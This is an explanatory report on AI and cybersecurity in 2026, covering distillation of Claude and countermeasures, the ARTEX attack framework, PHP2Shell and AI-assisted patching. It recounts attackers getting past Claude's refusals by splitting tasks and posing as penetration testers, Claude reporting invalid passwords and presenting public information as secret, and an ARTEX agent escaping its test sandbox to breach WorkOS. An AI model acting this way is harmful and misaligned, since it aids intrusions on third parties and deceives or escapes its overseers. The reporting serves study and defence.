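Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training. Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted form, and developers send it back with the next request so that Claude can continue. Distillers found that they could get Claude to write out the hidden reasoning by changing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, newer models reject encrypted reasoning if anything before it has changed. Honest developers who edit conversations, for example to shorten them, have to adapt their programs or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can cost more. Researchers who want to know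 how Claude reached an answer also lose evidence.

A provider can also secretly give suspected distillers worse answers. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5, and researchers objected that it could distort their tests of the model without their knowledge. In June Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It now visibly switches suspicious requests to an older model, although it acknowledged that distillers can probe visible safeguards more easily. Three months later the NSA, CISA and FBI advised US companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, which would again leave wrongly suspected researchers with no way of knowing that their answers had been altered.

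Watermarking can help a provider prove afterwards that its model was copied. One method uses a secret key to pick half of the possible tokens at each step, and makes the model slightly prefer that half. Ordinary text would contain about 500 favoured tokens per 1,000, and 600 would be very unlikely by chance. A student model trained on enough watermarked answers can pick up the same preference, which the provider can detect in the student's writing. But a distiller can weaken the mark by rewording the answers first. The preference may also slightly worsen answers that allow little choice of words, such as computer code, and it can be used to trace text that honest users wanted to keep anonymous.

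None of these measures stops a company from buying conversations that a proxy service has already saved. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to block than direct requests.

### Attack, breach of contract or competition

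The main reason to call distillation an attack is how the distillers got access. According to Anthropic, proxy services use stolen payment cards and access keys, which harms the people they were stolen from. CNAS thinks this may break US laws on wire fraud and unauthorised computer access. Unlike collecting normal answers through a paid account, tricking Claude into revealing encrypted reasoning also resembles ordinary hacking, because it gets around a technical protection.

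Anthropic's terms of service would still prohibit this kind of distillation. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and a company that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. Copyright may not help Anthropic either. Several experts quoted by Shen argued that distillation is not theft of intellectual property because a model's output is not copyrighted.

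Other critics see the dispute as ordinary competition. Developers everywhere use distillation, and Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, a US start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate training data for its own model. However, Moonshot had published that model's weights, while Anthropic forbids others to distill its models. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens at its launch, compared with $50 for Fable. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that US companies would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they feared the competition (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). The companies can reply that nobody will want to pay to develop new abilities if rivals can copy them cheaply.

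The US companies also built their models on other people's work. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, responded to the February accusation by asking how anyone dared steal what Anthropic had "stolen" from programmers, according to Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. An author whose book helped train Claude might wonder why Anthropic could use it without permission when others may not train their models on Claude's answers.

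Open research also depends on distillation. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, used it to develop its open model Olmo 3. CNAS wants sanctions to cover only unauthorised, large-scale extraction for foreign adversaries, so that ordinary research stays legal. A broader ban on training with another model's answers would do little to deter companies that already use false accounts, but universities and small developers would probably obey it.

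## ARTEX, an open-source testing tool used in break-ins

Because Claude runs on Anthropic's computers, the company can block hackers as well as distillers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

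Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with break-ins. The attackers got around this by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and by telling Claude that it worked for a security company testing a client's defences. Claude sometimes slowed them down by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret, so someone had to check its results.

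Security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would have let others check the story or look for the same attackers in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, did not believe the attackers could get so much more cooperation from Claude than everyone else does. The figure of 80 to 90% also depends on what one counts, because an agent that sends thousands of requests performs most of the steps even if people make every important decision.

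### Attacks without a provider to stop them

Anthropic ended the campaign by banning the accounts. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) points out that nearly every successful shutdown of this kind since 2024 has depended on a provider willing to turn off the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't need an account that a provider could close.

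An agent framework is ready-made software that connects a model to tools. If the framework works with any model, attackers can choose one that is cheap and complies with their requests. The FBI said in an alert of 13 November 2026, quoted in Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), that attackers using one such framework, ARTEX, mostly chose DeepSeek's "Flash" models. These were capable and fairly cheap, and had no visible safeguards when the user described the job as penetration testing.

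Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. The technical steps are largely the same as in a criminal attack, and an AI model usually cannot check whether the owner agreed. The attackers who misled Claude in 2025 exploited this problem.

Attackers do not have to run an open-weight model themselves, because many companies rent out access to such models. Any of these companies could close an attacker's account, but the attacker could then rent the same model from another company.

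### How ARTEX works

A Chinese developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program, on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect one from Anthropic, DeepSeek or another developer (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). In September, ARTEX won a contest that the Chinese company Baidu held for AI attack tools.

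IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) outlines the design, based on research by Wiz, a cloud-security company that belongs to Google:

1. The user enters a target and an objective.
2. A planner agent chooses the next step.
3. Worker agents carry it out with ordinary testing tools, such as nmap, which lists the services that a computer offers to a network.
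4. The workers add their results to a shared graph, a record of the systems and weaknesses found so far and how they are connected.
5. The planner uses the updated graph to choose the next step.

Suppose a hospital hires someone to test its network. One worker agent finds an outdated program on a forgotten web server, and another finds that the server can connect to the patient database. Once both facts are in the graph, the planner can identify a possible route from the internet to the patients' records, and the tester can tell the hospital to close that route first.

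Older automatic scanners work through a fixed list of checks and leave a person to combine the results. An agent can also try something else when a step fails. According to Wiz, when a login page started limiting attempts, the agent moved to another page on the same server.

### How the program spread

Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks. After break-ins at South Korean banks made it famous, Autumn-27 removed the code from GitHub on 8 October. The developer denied any part in the attacks, said they went against the tool's purpose, and promised not to release any more versions publicly. By then, people had copied, or "forked", the project on GitHub more than 12,000 times. Someone published an English translation on the day the developer removed the code.

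ARTEX users control the program through a web page called a console. Every version shows the same small icon in the browser tab, so researchers can search the internet for consoles that their owners have left publicly visible. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after ARTEX was withdrawn. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

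The withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading, but the count does not show that the withdrawal made it spread more. News of the break-ins was reaching a wide audience in the same weeks, and even more people might have installed the program if the original had stayed online. The count is also rough, because it includes a console twice if the owner moves it to a new address and leaves out consoles that careful owners have hidden.

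In early November, Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported 1,465 computers with exposed consoles for Censys, a company that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. Many of the consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the installations were running alongside other malicious tools. The purpose of the others is mostly unknown. More than 800 required no password, according to Сизов (2026) in *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті*, so a stranger could have used them to attack someone else.

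### South Korea's financial firms

The first break-ins to draw wide attention came to light in South Korea on 30 September. A week later, Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that they had affected seven institutions and at least 68,000 people. By 14 October, the totals had risen to 16 financial firms and about 100,000 records, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The firms included four large banks, savings banks, lenders and cryptocurrency businesses.

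The attackers obtained names, contact details and resident registration numbers, and in some cases customers' incomes and borrowing history. Regulators found no sign that the attackers had taken account or card numbers. A bank can replace a stolen card in days, but South Koreans can change their registration number only in limited circumstances, so criminals may be able to use a leaked one for years.

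According to Vehent, at least two of the services that the attackers got in through had a familiar flaw. They showed a record to anyone who supplied its number, without checking whether the record belonged to that person. One service let customers check the progress of a loan application, and the other was a mobile system for employees. The attackers tried number after number from dozens of internet addresses. Each request looked normal, so a bank could have noticed the theft only by looking at many requests together.

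South Korean officials suspect that AI agents carried out the attacks. The best public evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which found ARTEX settings and session records on the attackers' servers after a break-in at one finance company. Regulators had not yet established whether the same group attacked all 16 targets.

President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people hack easily without specialised skills. Weak security at some financial companies had also made hacking easier. Regulators inspected 555 companies and found deficiencies at 130 (23%). Common problems included missing security updates, poor checks on who may use external systems, and no monitoring at night.

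### The ConnectWise compromise

In October attackers also reached many organisations through one supplier, ConnectWise, which makes software for companies that manage other organisations' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies data from Microsoft 365, so customers had given it standing permission to sign in to their systems. The attackers obtained the service's credentials and signed in as the service.

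Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it links to the Chinese state. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's finding that the group used ARTEX to reach more than 2,250 Microsoft customers at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. If the group spread its attempts evenly, each customer received little more than one a minute. Microsoft runs the sign-in service for all of them, so it was much better placed to notice the attack than any single customer.

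In several cases, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Such access can let an intruder read other people's data and create new ways in. But Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that most of the targeting failed. On Sunday 11 October alone, Microsoft counted more than 111,000 failed sign-ins. At the highest rate, 2,900 a minute, that many would take about 38 minutes, so that rate probably did not last long.

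Nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout, which blocks an account after too many wrong passwords. This old and simple defence worked against most of the password guessing, but it does not stop an attacker who signs in with valid credentials, as the intruders did with the backup service.

### Other groups and the official warnings

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have misused the program: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups it links to China, "Sleet" for groups it links to North Korea, and "Storm" with a number as a provisional name. Storm-3358 is financially motivated and began using ARTEX to attack financial organisations in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

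McCarthy and Ramati (2026), who work for Wiz, warn in *Agentic Attacks* against treating all ARTEX attacks as one campaign, because many unrelated people use the tool. On 23 November they wrote that software companies had disclosed another 20 related incidents in about three weeks. Some of the attackers used other frameworks, such as Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike.

On 24 November the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. In early December CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators that involved automated AI tools.

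The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that attackers had been using this whole class of tools against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not name the targets or the attackers and announced no arrests. It did publish 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but cloud companies reassign addresses, so an organisation that blocks the whole list without checking it may shut out innocent users.

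### How much of this is new

Most investigators find that attacks using ARTEX are faster but rely on known methods, although Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes them as "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". Microsoft writes that ARTEX helps attackers accelerate their "existing workflows". Storm-0940, for example, was guessing passwords and misusing approved applications before it adopted ARTEX. Wiz also found no new techniques in the attacks it studied. The NCSC called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

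These attacks mostly relied on known kinds of flaw, leaked credentials and weak passwords. AI can also find previously unknown flaws, as it did with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Good security practice gives less protection against flaws that have no fix.

People still choose the targets. In March 2026, before ARTEX appeared, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* reported that human operators who used AI kept control of objectives, targeting and the decision to deploy an attack. Later evidence mostly fits this. CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at key points (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*). Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reported signs of scripted tools and a human operator in the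 company's ConnectWise data.

In one break-in, however, nobody chose the target. A researcher was using ARTEX to run security benchmarks when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which provides services to software developers. The agent obtained customer data, which the researcher later deleted. WorkOS acknowledged that its own security failings had made the break-in possible and delayed its discovery.

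The agents are also conspicuous. McCarthy and Ramati describe agents that tried every available page and put words such as "pentest" in the names of accounts and programs they created. Wiz's existing detection rules caught much of this activity. Spies who want to remain in a network for months may prefer to work slowly and quietly. But investigators are more likely to notice noisy attacks, so known cases may make AI agents look clumsier than they are.

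### Why speed matters

Attackers can defeat a defence that used to work by carrying out an old technique faster than the defenders can respond. In a case Microsoft investigated, intruders used CyberStrikeAI against an internet provider. Seven minutes after the first recorded command, they were searching the provider's subscriber records. Within 13 minutes they had put remote-control programs on three more servers. When a request failed, the agent changed its settings and tried again. When the network blocked its outbound connection, the agent found a route through another server.

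Microsoft timed the attack from the first command it could recover, so the preparation may have taken much longer. Even so, a security team that takes an hour to read an alarm, phone a manager and disconnect a server would have been too late to protect the subscribers' data. In a different case, an ARTEX agent went from searching GitHub for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes.

Speed also makes up for a low success rate, as repeated attempts do in prompt injection. An attacker who tries 2,250 organisations can expect to break into about 22 of them, even if the attack works on only 1%. Schools and small clinics can therefore become worth attacking, much as Brundage and colleagues forecast in 2018.

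### Automatic containment

The FBI wants organisations to let software take the first defensive steps, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). A program should cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected systems at once, and staff should then review its actions. Payments should still require a person's approval.

Acting before anyone has checked the alarm means that the program will sometimes interrupt innocent people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on three things: the probability p that the alarm is real, the damage D that acting immediately would prevent, and the cost C of a mistaken interruption. Immediate action is better on average when

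p × D > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + D)

If signing an employee out loses 10 minutes of work and stopping an intruder early saves 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, the program should act when the chance that the alarm is real is more than about 1 in 600. Disconnecting a hospital's medication records could do as much harm as the intrusion itself, in which case the program should disconnect them only if the alarm is more likely than not to be real.

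This calculation leaves out attackers who set off the alarm on purpose. Someone who can make a hospital's server look infected could get the hospital's own software to disconnect it. Mistakes can also affect many organisations at once if they use the same product. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Software that looks for unusual behaviour is more likely to raise false alarms about people who travel, work at night or hide their location with a privacy service. In one campaign that Wiz tracked, nearly every request came through a different home or internet-provider address, and the attacker used more than 220 addresses against a single target. Blocking these addresses would do little to stop the attacker and could cut off uninvolved households.

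To recognise unusual behaviour, the software has to keep records of normal behaviour, such as when employees sign in and which files they open. An employer could use the same records to find out who arrives late or who may have talked to a journalist. Organisations can reduce this risk by deleting the records quickly and letting only the security team see them. But investigators may need old records to learn how an intruder got in.

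### Organisations without a night shift

Microsoft notes that agents can work "around the clock, on weekends, and on holidays". Few small organisations can do the same. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five once they take holidays. A town council with a single computer specialist may not learn of a Friday-night break-in until Monday.

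In South Korea, regulators found that security deficiencies were relatively widespread among electronic payment services and online investment firms. Many small organisations elsewhere hire an outside company to run their computers. This gives them skills they could not otherwise afford, but a break-in at that company can expose all of its clients. In *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that makes tools for such providers, said that AI had removed "any margin of error" for those who are weak on security fundamentals. In the past, he said, they could often make mistakes and get by on luck.

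Automatic containment could help these organisations most because they have nobody to respond at night, but its mistakes could also cause them more trouble because nobody would be there to undo them. Outside help may be slow to arrive. Wiz's emergency response team has received three times as many requests as before, and McCarthy and Ramati describe demand across the industry as overwhelming.

The simplest improvements are installing updates, removing unused accounts, and requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in. A technologist at EFF gave individuals similar advice in Newsweek. But South Korean bank customers could not have protected their records with better passwords, because a loan service was showing those records to strangers.

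### Whether to publish attack tools

The dispute over publishing attack tools is much older than ARTEX. In 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched networks for weaknesses, and critics feared a wave of break-ins. Metasploit, a free collection of exploits, followed in 2003, and both penetration testers and criminals came to rely on it. Attackers have also used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, for years. Zorz sees ARTEX following the same path, but much faster.

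Supporters of publication argue that defenders need realistic tools. WorkOS, for example, now uses ARTEX to test its own systems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes how a good agent can help a defender. Ten professionals and several AI agents had permission to test a university network of about 8,000 computers. The study's own framework, ARTEMIS, which is unrelated to ARTEX, found nine real vulnerabilities and did better than nine of the ten professionals. About one in five of its reports was wrong, so someone still had to check them.

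A free tool matters most to people who cannot hire security professionals or who have no access to the strongest security models, such as Claude Mythos. Public code also helps defenders recognise attacks. For example, the company ReversingLabs studied 184 versions from 11 forks of ARTEX to find behaviour they shared. Restricting one program may achieve little when attackers can switch to several similar ones. EFF has long argued that publishing code is speech. A US appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, although it did not rule out all regulation.

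The argument for restricting ARTEX is that it helps unskilled attackers more than older tools did. It makes many of the decisions that Metasploit leaves to the user, such as which exploit to use and what to do once inside. The people whose records attackers stole had no say in ARTEX's publication, and benefited from it only if their bank used it for testing. The WorkOS case suggests that even well-meaning users can lose control of such a tool.

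Restrictions can have some effect. Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike and vets its buyers, reported in 2025 that the unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% over two years, after court orders and police action against the servers running them. Some attackers may have switched to other tools. Fortra also had a commercial reason to pursue the copies and the staff to do it, whereas Autumn-27 had already given ARTEX away.

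Broad rules on attack tools can easily restrict security researchers too. In 2013, 41 countries agreed to control exports of "intrusion software". Researchers objected that the wording could require them to get a licence before reporting a flaw to a company abroad, and in 2017 the countries added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Since 2021, GitHub has used a narrower rule that allows tools that serve both attack and defence, but lets it restrict material that directly supports an ongoing harmful campaign. To work against ARTEX, such a restriction would have had to come before thousands of people copied the code.

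Developers can also release tools with safer settings. ARTEX shipped with its console open to the internet, and many users never changed the default password. Before it starts, a testing tool could require users to prove they control the target, for example by placing a code on the website. This would prevent some accidents and stop some careless beginners, but if the tool is open source, a competent attacker could delete the check and share the altered version.

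## PHP2Shell, critical flaws found with AI

While attackers used ARTEX mostly against familiar weaknesses, researchers used AI to find two serious new ones in PHP, a free programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, a stranger could run programs on a web server just by sending it requests. The pair of flaws goes by the name PHP2Shell. (A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, and attackers often try to get one on someone else's computer.)

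### What went wrong in PHP's memory

A running program reserves pieces of memory, stores data in them and releases them for reuse. PHP is written in C, a language that leaves most of this memory management to the programmer. Nothing automatically stops a C program from using a piece of memory after releasing it.

A program can release a piece of memory but keep its address. If the memory is then reused, the old address leads to the new contents, which an attacker can try to choose. Some pieces of memory determine which instruction the program carries out next, so an attacker who can replace their contents may be able to take over the program.

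PHP limits how much memory each request can use, and breaks off any request that reaches the limit. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two ways in which this could go wrong:

- If a request reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half prepared and later treat it as complete.
- A fatal error at the wrong point could leave PHP with a reference to memory from an earlier request, like the old cloakroom ticket. A later request could then use that memory.

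Where PHP runs inside the Apache web server, a common arrangement, an attacker could trigger the first flaw before any of the website's own code started. Careful programming by the site's owner could not have prevented this. PHP's developers rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), both flaws affected every version since 5.4.0, released in 2012.

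### From a suspicion to a working attack

People had come close to finding the first flaw several times before the security company Calif reported it. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* begins in 2004, when Stefan Esser, who now works with Calif, found an attack based on PHP's memory limit. In 2020, someone reported that certain long inputs made PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind, but few people paid attention.

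In 2024 the company Quarkslab spent two months on PHP's first outside security audit in years. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) acknowledges that the budget was too small to cover all the code. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab reported, a developer working for the Foundation noticed the first signs of the memory flaw, though Calif credits the auditors. Someone suggested that an attack might be possible, but nobody found a way to carry one out.

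PHP's security team drew up several repairs but could not agree on one. According to Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, one repair would have stopped some existing programs from working, another would have made servers easier to overload, and a third would have required changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team has begun to allow majority decisions.

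Calif began its own audit on 30 July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme that pays for security work on open-source software. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had a partial attack within days, then reported a working one on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. Wiz followed with its own report on 24 August, after using both GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### What AI contributed

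OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find flaws of this size before criminals do. Calif was more modest, saying it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Calif's view that no model can find "all bugs" from simple prompts, "at least for now".

The record mostly supports Calif. The PHP project had scanned its code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, evidently without learning of a practical attack. Calif found one after asking questions based on Esser's old work. But Wiz found one independently only 13 days later, so one company's expertise was probably not essential. The AI-assisted researchers added the route from a suspicious error to control of a server, which people had failed to find in 2024. Nobody has measured how long the same experts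 would have needed without AI.

Another case from July involved much less human guidance. In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), a researcher describes spending $25 to find a way to take over sites that use WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Brokers who resell such attacks, often to governments, pay $500,000 for one, according to the post's title. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* explains that the researchers adapted a prompt OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem, telling the model to spend at least six hours finding a complete attack, with up to four agents.

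### The leak

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and agree on a date for publishing it, by which time a fix should be ready. This is called coordinated disclosure. For PHP, many companies had to keep the secret, because those that distribute PHP to users received the fix in advance to prepare their own updates. The agreed publication date was 22 October.

The plan fell apart over about a day (times are in UTC):

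1. On 20 October at about 15:00, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, with an incorrect severity score of 10 but no technical details. The Foundation moved the release forward by one day. It did not publish at once, because distributors were still packaging the fix and many users would have had no easy way to install it.
2. At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people to develop attacks.
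3. Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard published packages that contained the fix. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the Foundation's complaint that this let any attacker study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.
4. At about 14:00, PHP released the fixes. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), the developer Daniel Scherzer published the code at 6:30 in the morning, local time, after four hours of sleep.

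CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, and Britain's NCSC had advised organisations to take systems offline. Companies and governments disconnected hundreds of websites that day. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

### Why a fix helps attackers

An attacker who has both the old and the new version of a program can compare them. PHP has more than a million lines of code, but a security fix changes only a small part of it. If the new version adds a check that some data is complete before using it, the attacker learns that the old version lacked this check and can look for a way to supply incomplete data. Attackers can also compare packages like Chainguard's, which contain the program as machine code, though this takes more work.

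AI makes it faster to work out an attack once a fix is released. Searchlight Cyber held back the details of the WordPress flaw over a weekend so that site owners could update, but two other security companies worked out the whole attack on their own in that time. Users who wait a week to install a fix may therefore be at greater risk than they were before its release, when few people knew about the flaw.

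Many PHP users will wait much longer for a fix. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a Google service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, reported running versions that PHP no longer supports. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a fix. These figures count servers visible on the internet, and an attacker could not necessarily take over all of them, because a successful attack also depends on a server's settings. Volunteers and companies have adapted the fix to some unsupported versions, but server owners still have to find and install it.

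### Attempts and successful attacks

Reports of when attackers began to use PHP2Shell seem to contradict each other, mainly because some count attempts and others count successes.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest suspicious requests to 17 October, four days before the fix. OffSeq recorded its first on 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) reports that CrowdSec's software had blocked 17 internet addresses before PHP published the flaws. Some of these early requests may have come from somebody who had heard about the flaws before they were published. Others may have been tests by the companies that knew about the flaws, or unrelated traffic, since attackers have long overloaded servers by using up their memory.

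Attempts then became common. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded about 209,000 by 28 October on the company's decoys, servers put online to attract attackers. Only two succeeded, both on 28 October and from the same address. Attackers had broken into another researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to use. OffSeq's decoys only imitated PHP, so they could record attempts but not show whether an attack would have worked.

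*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) contains the most serious report of real victims. China-linked hackers reportedly used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government. Firewalls control traffic in and out of a network, and some run PHP for their settings pages. Such a break-in could do more damage than the loss of an ordinary website, but it is much smaller than the mass attack that people feared. Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) later called the flaws "widely exploited". Attempts were widespread, but this evidence does not show that successful attacks were.

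### Whether the response was excessive

By December, security specialists were debating whether PHP2Shell had been an emergency or, in the words of Irei's headline, "mass hysteria". The best evidence for the sceptics is an experiment described in *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (Pavur, 2026). Pavur put the key to $500 of bitcoin on a cheap server with a vulnerable version of PHP and invited the public to steal it. Tens of thousands of people tried over about 26 hours. Two started the program that could read the key, and only one of them retrieved it.

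The winner had tailored the attack to that particular server. The need for tailoring probably explains why so many others failed. An attacker has to know or guess how the target arranges its memory, and a wrong guess usually crashes a process. Criminal groups that had been excited about PHP2Shell also came to see it as impractical, according to research that Pavur cites. Pavur concluded that the flaws were real but that unskilled people with AI could not yet exploit them.

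Some conditions made the contest harder than a real attack. The crowd kept crashing the server, and $500 is little reward for weeks of work. A government agency could spend those weeks on one valuable target. The contest also took place after the fix, so it provides little evidence of what criminals could have done with Calif's finished attack.

Officials also had to decide on 20 and 21 October, when they knew that working attacks existed and that a video of one was spreading, but not how hard it would be to copy. For a tax office or a hospital, going offline for a few hours was reasonable to protect its records. It was harder to justify for a site that held no private data and gave people information they needed that day. The warnings led many owners to update or disconnect before attackers could reach them, so the low number of victims does not prove that the warnings were unnecessary.

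Nobody could respond this way every month. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that PHP left a third, related flaw for a routine release because it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws. If each had led to the same alarm, owners would have had to choose between frequent closures and ignoring the warnings.

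### Using AI to repair software

AI can also write fixes. The largest public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. DARPA gave the systems real open-source programs into which it had inserted flaws. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it. It could then submit a patch, which had to stop the attack without breaking the program's normal functions. Teams earned more points for a good patch than for finding a flaw.

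Together, the systems found 54 (86%) of the flaws DARPA had inserted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152, which is little compared with a security specialist's wages. The teams agreed to publish their systems, so anyone responsible for a program can use them, though attackers can also use the part that finds flaws.

The contest tested a narrower skill than fixing PHP required, because it counted a patch as good if the program still passed its tests. PHP's developers had already thought of several patches in 2024, but could not decide whether to break old websites, risk overloaded servers or impose work on extension developers. An AI system could have written all three versions in an afternoon, but PHP's developers would still have had to decide which users to burden.

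Finding flaws therefore seems to be speeding up more than fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic said maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws its Mythos model had found. Maintainers have had time to patch more since that early figure, but no public count covers flaws found and fixed across all software.

### Reports that volunteers have to check

*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains how easy-to-produce AI-written reports have affected PHP's small team of volunteers and contractors. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, with more still waiting. Some reports came from automated testing programs that ran PHP in ways no real website does.

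Ruling out a false report can take as long as confirming a real flaw. The team uses OpenAI's tools to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. Daubois welcomes reports written with AI as long as the sender has reproduced the problem and understands it.

The developers of curl, a free data transfer program used in billions of devices, had a similar problem earlier. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI text and only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. If three people spend an hour each checking every report, they spend 60 hours of work per real vulnerability. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports because the money encouraged people to send in whatever a chatbot produced. It had paid about $100,000 for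 more than 80 real vulnerabilities since 2019, so the decision also removed a reason for competent researchers to look for them.

Yet Stenberg has also praised AI tools. In the autumn of 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers used several of them to examine curl and sent a list that led to about 50 fixes, mostly for minor bugs. Unlike the people who sent worthless reports, Rogers had checked the results before sending them.

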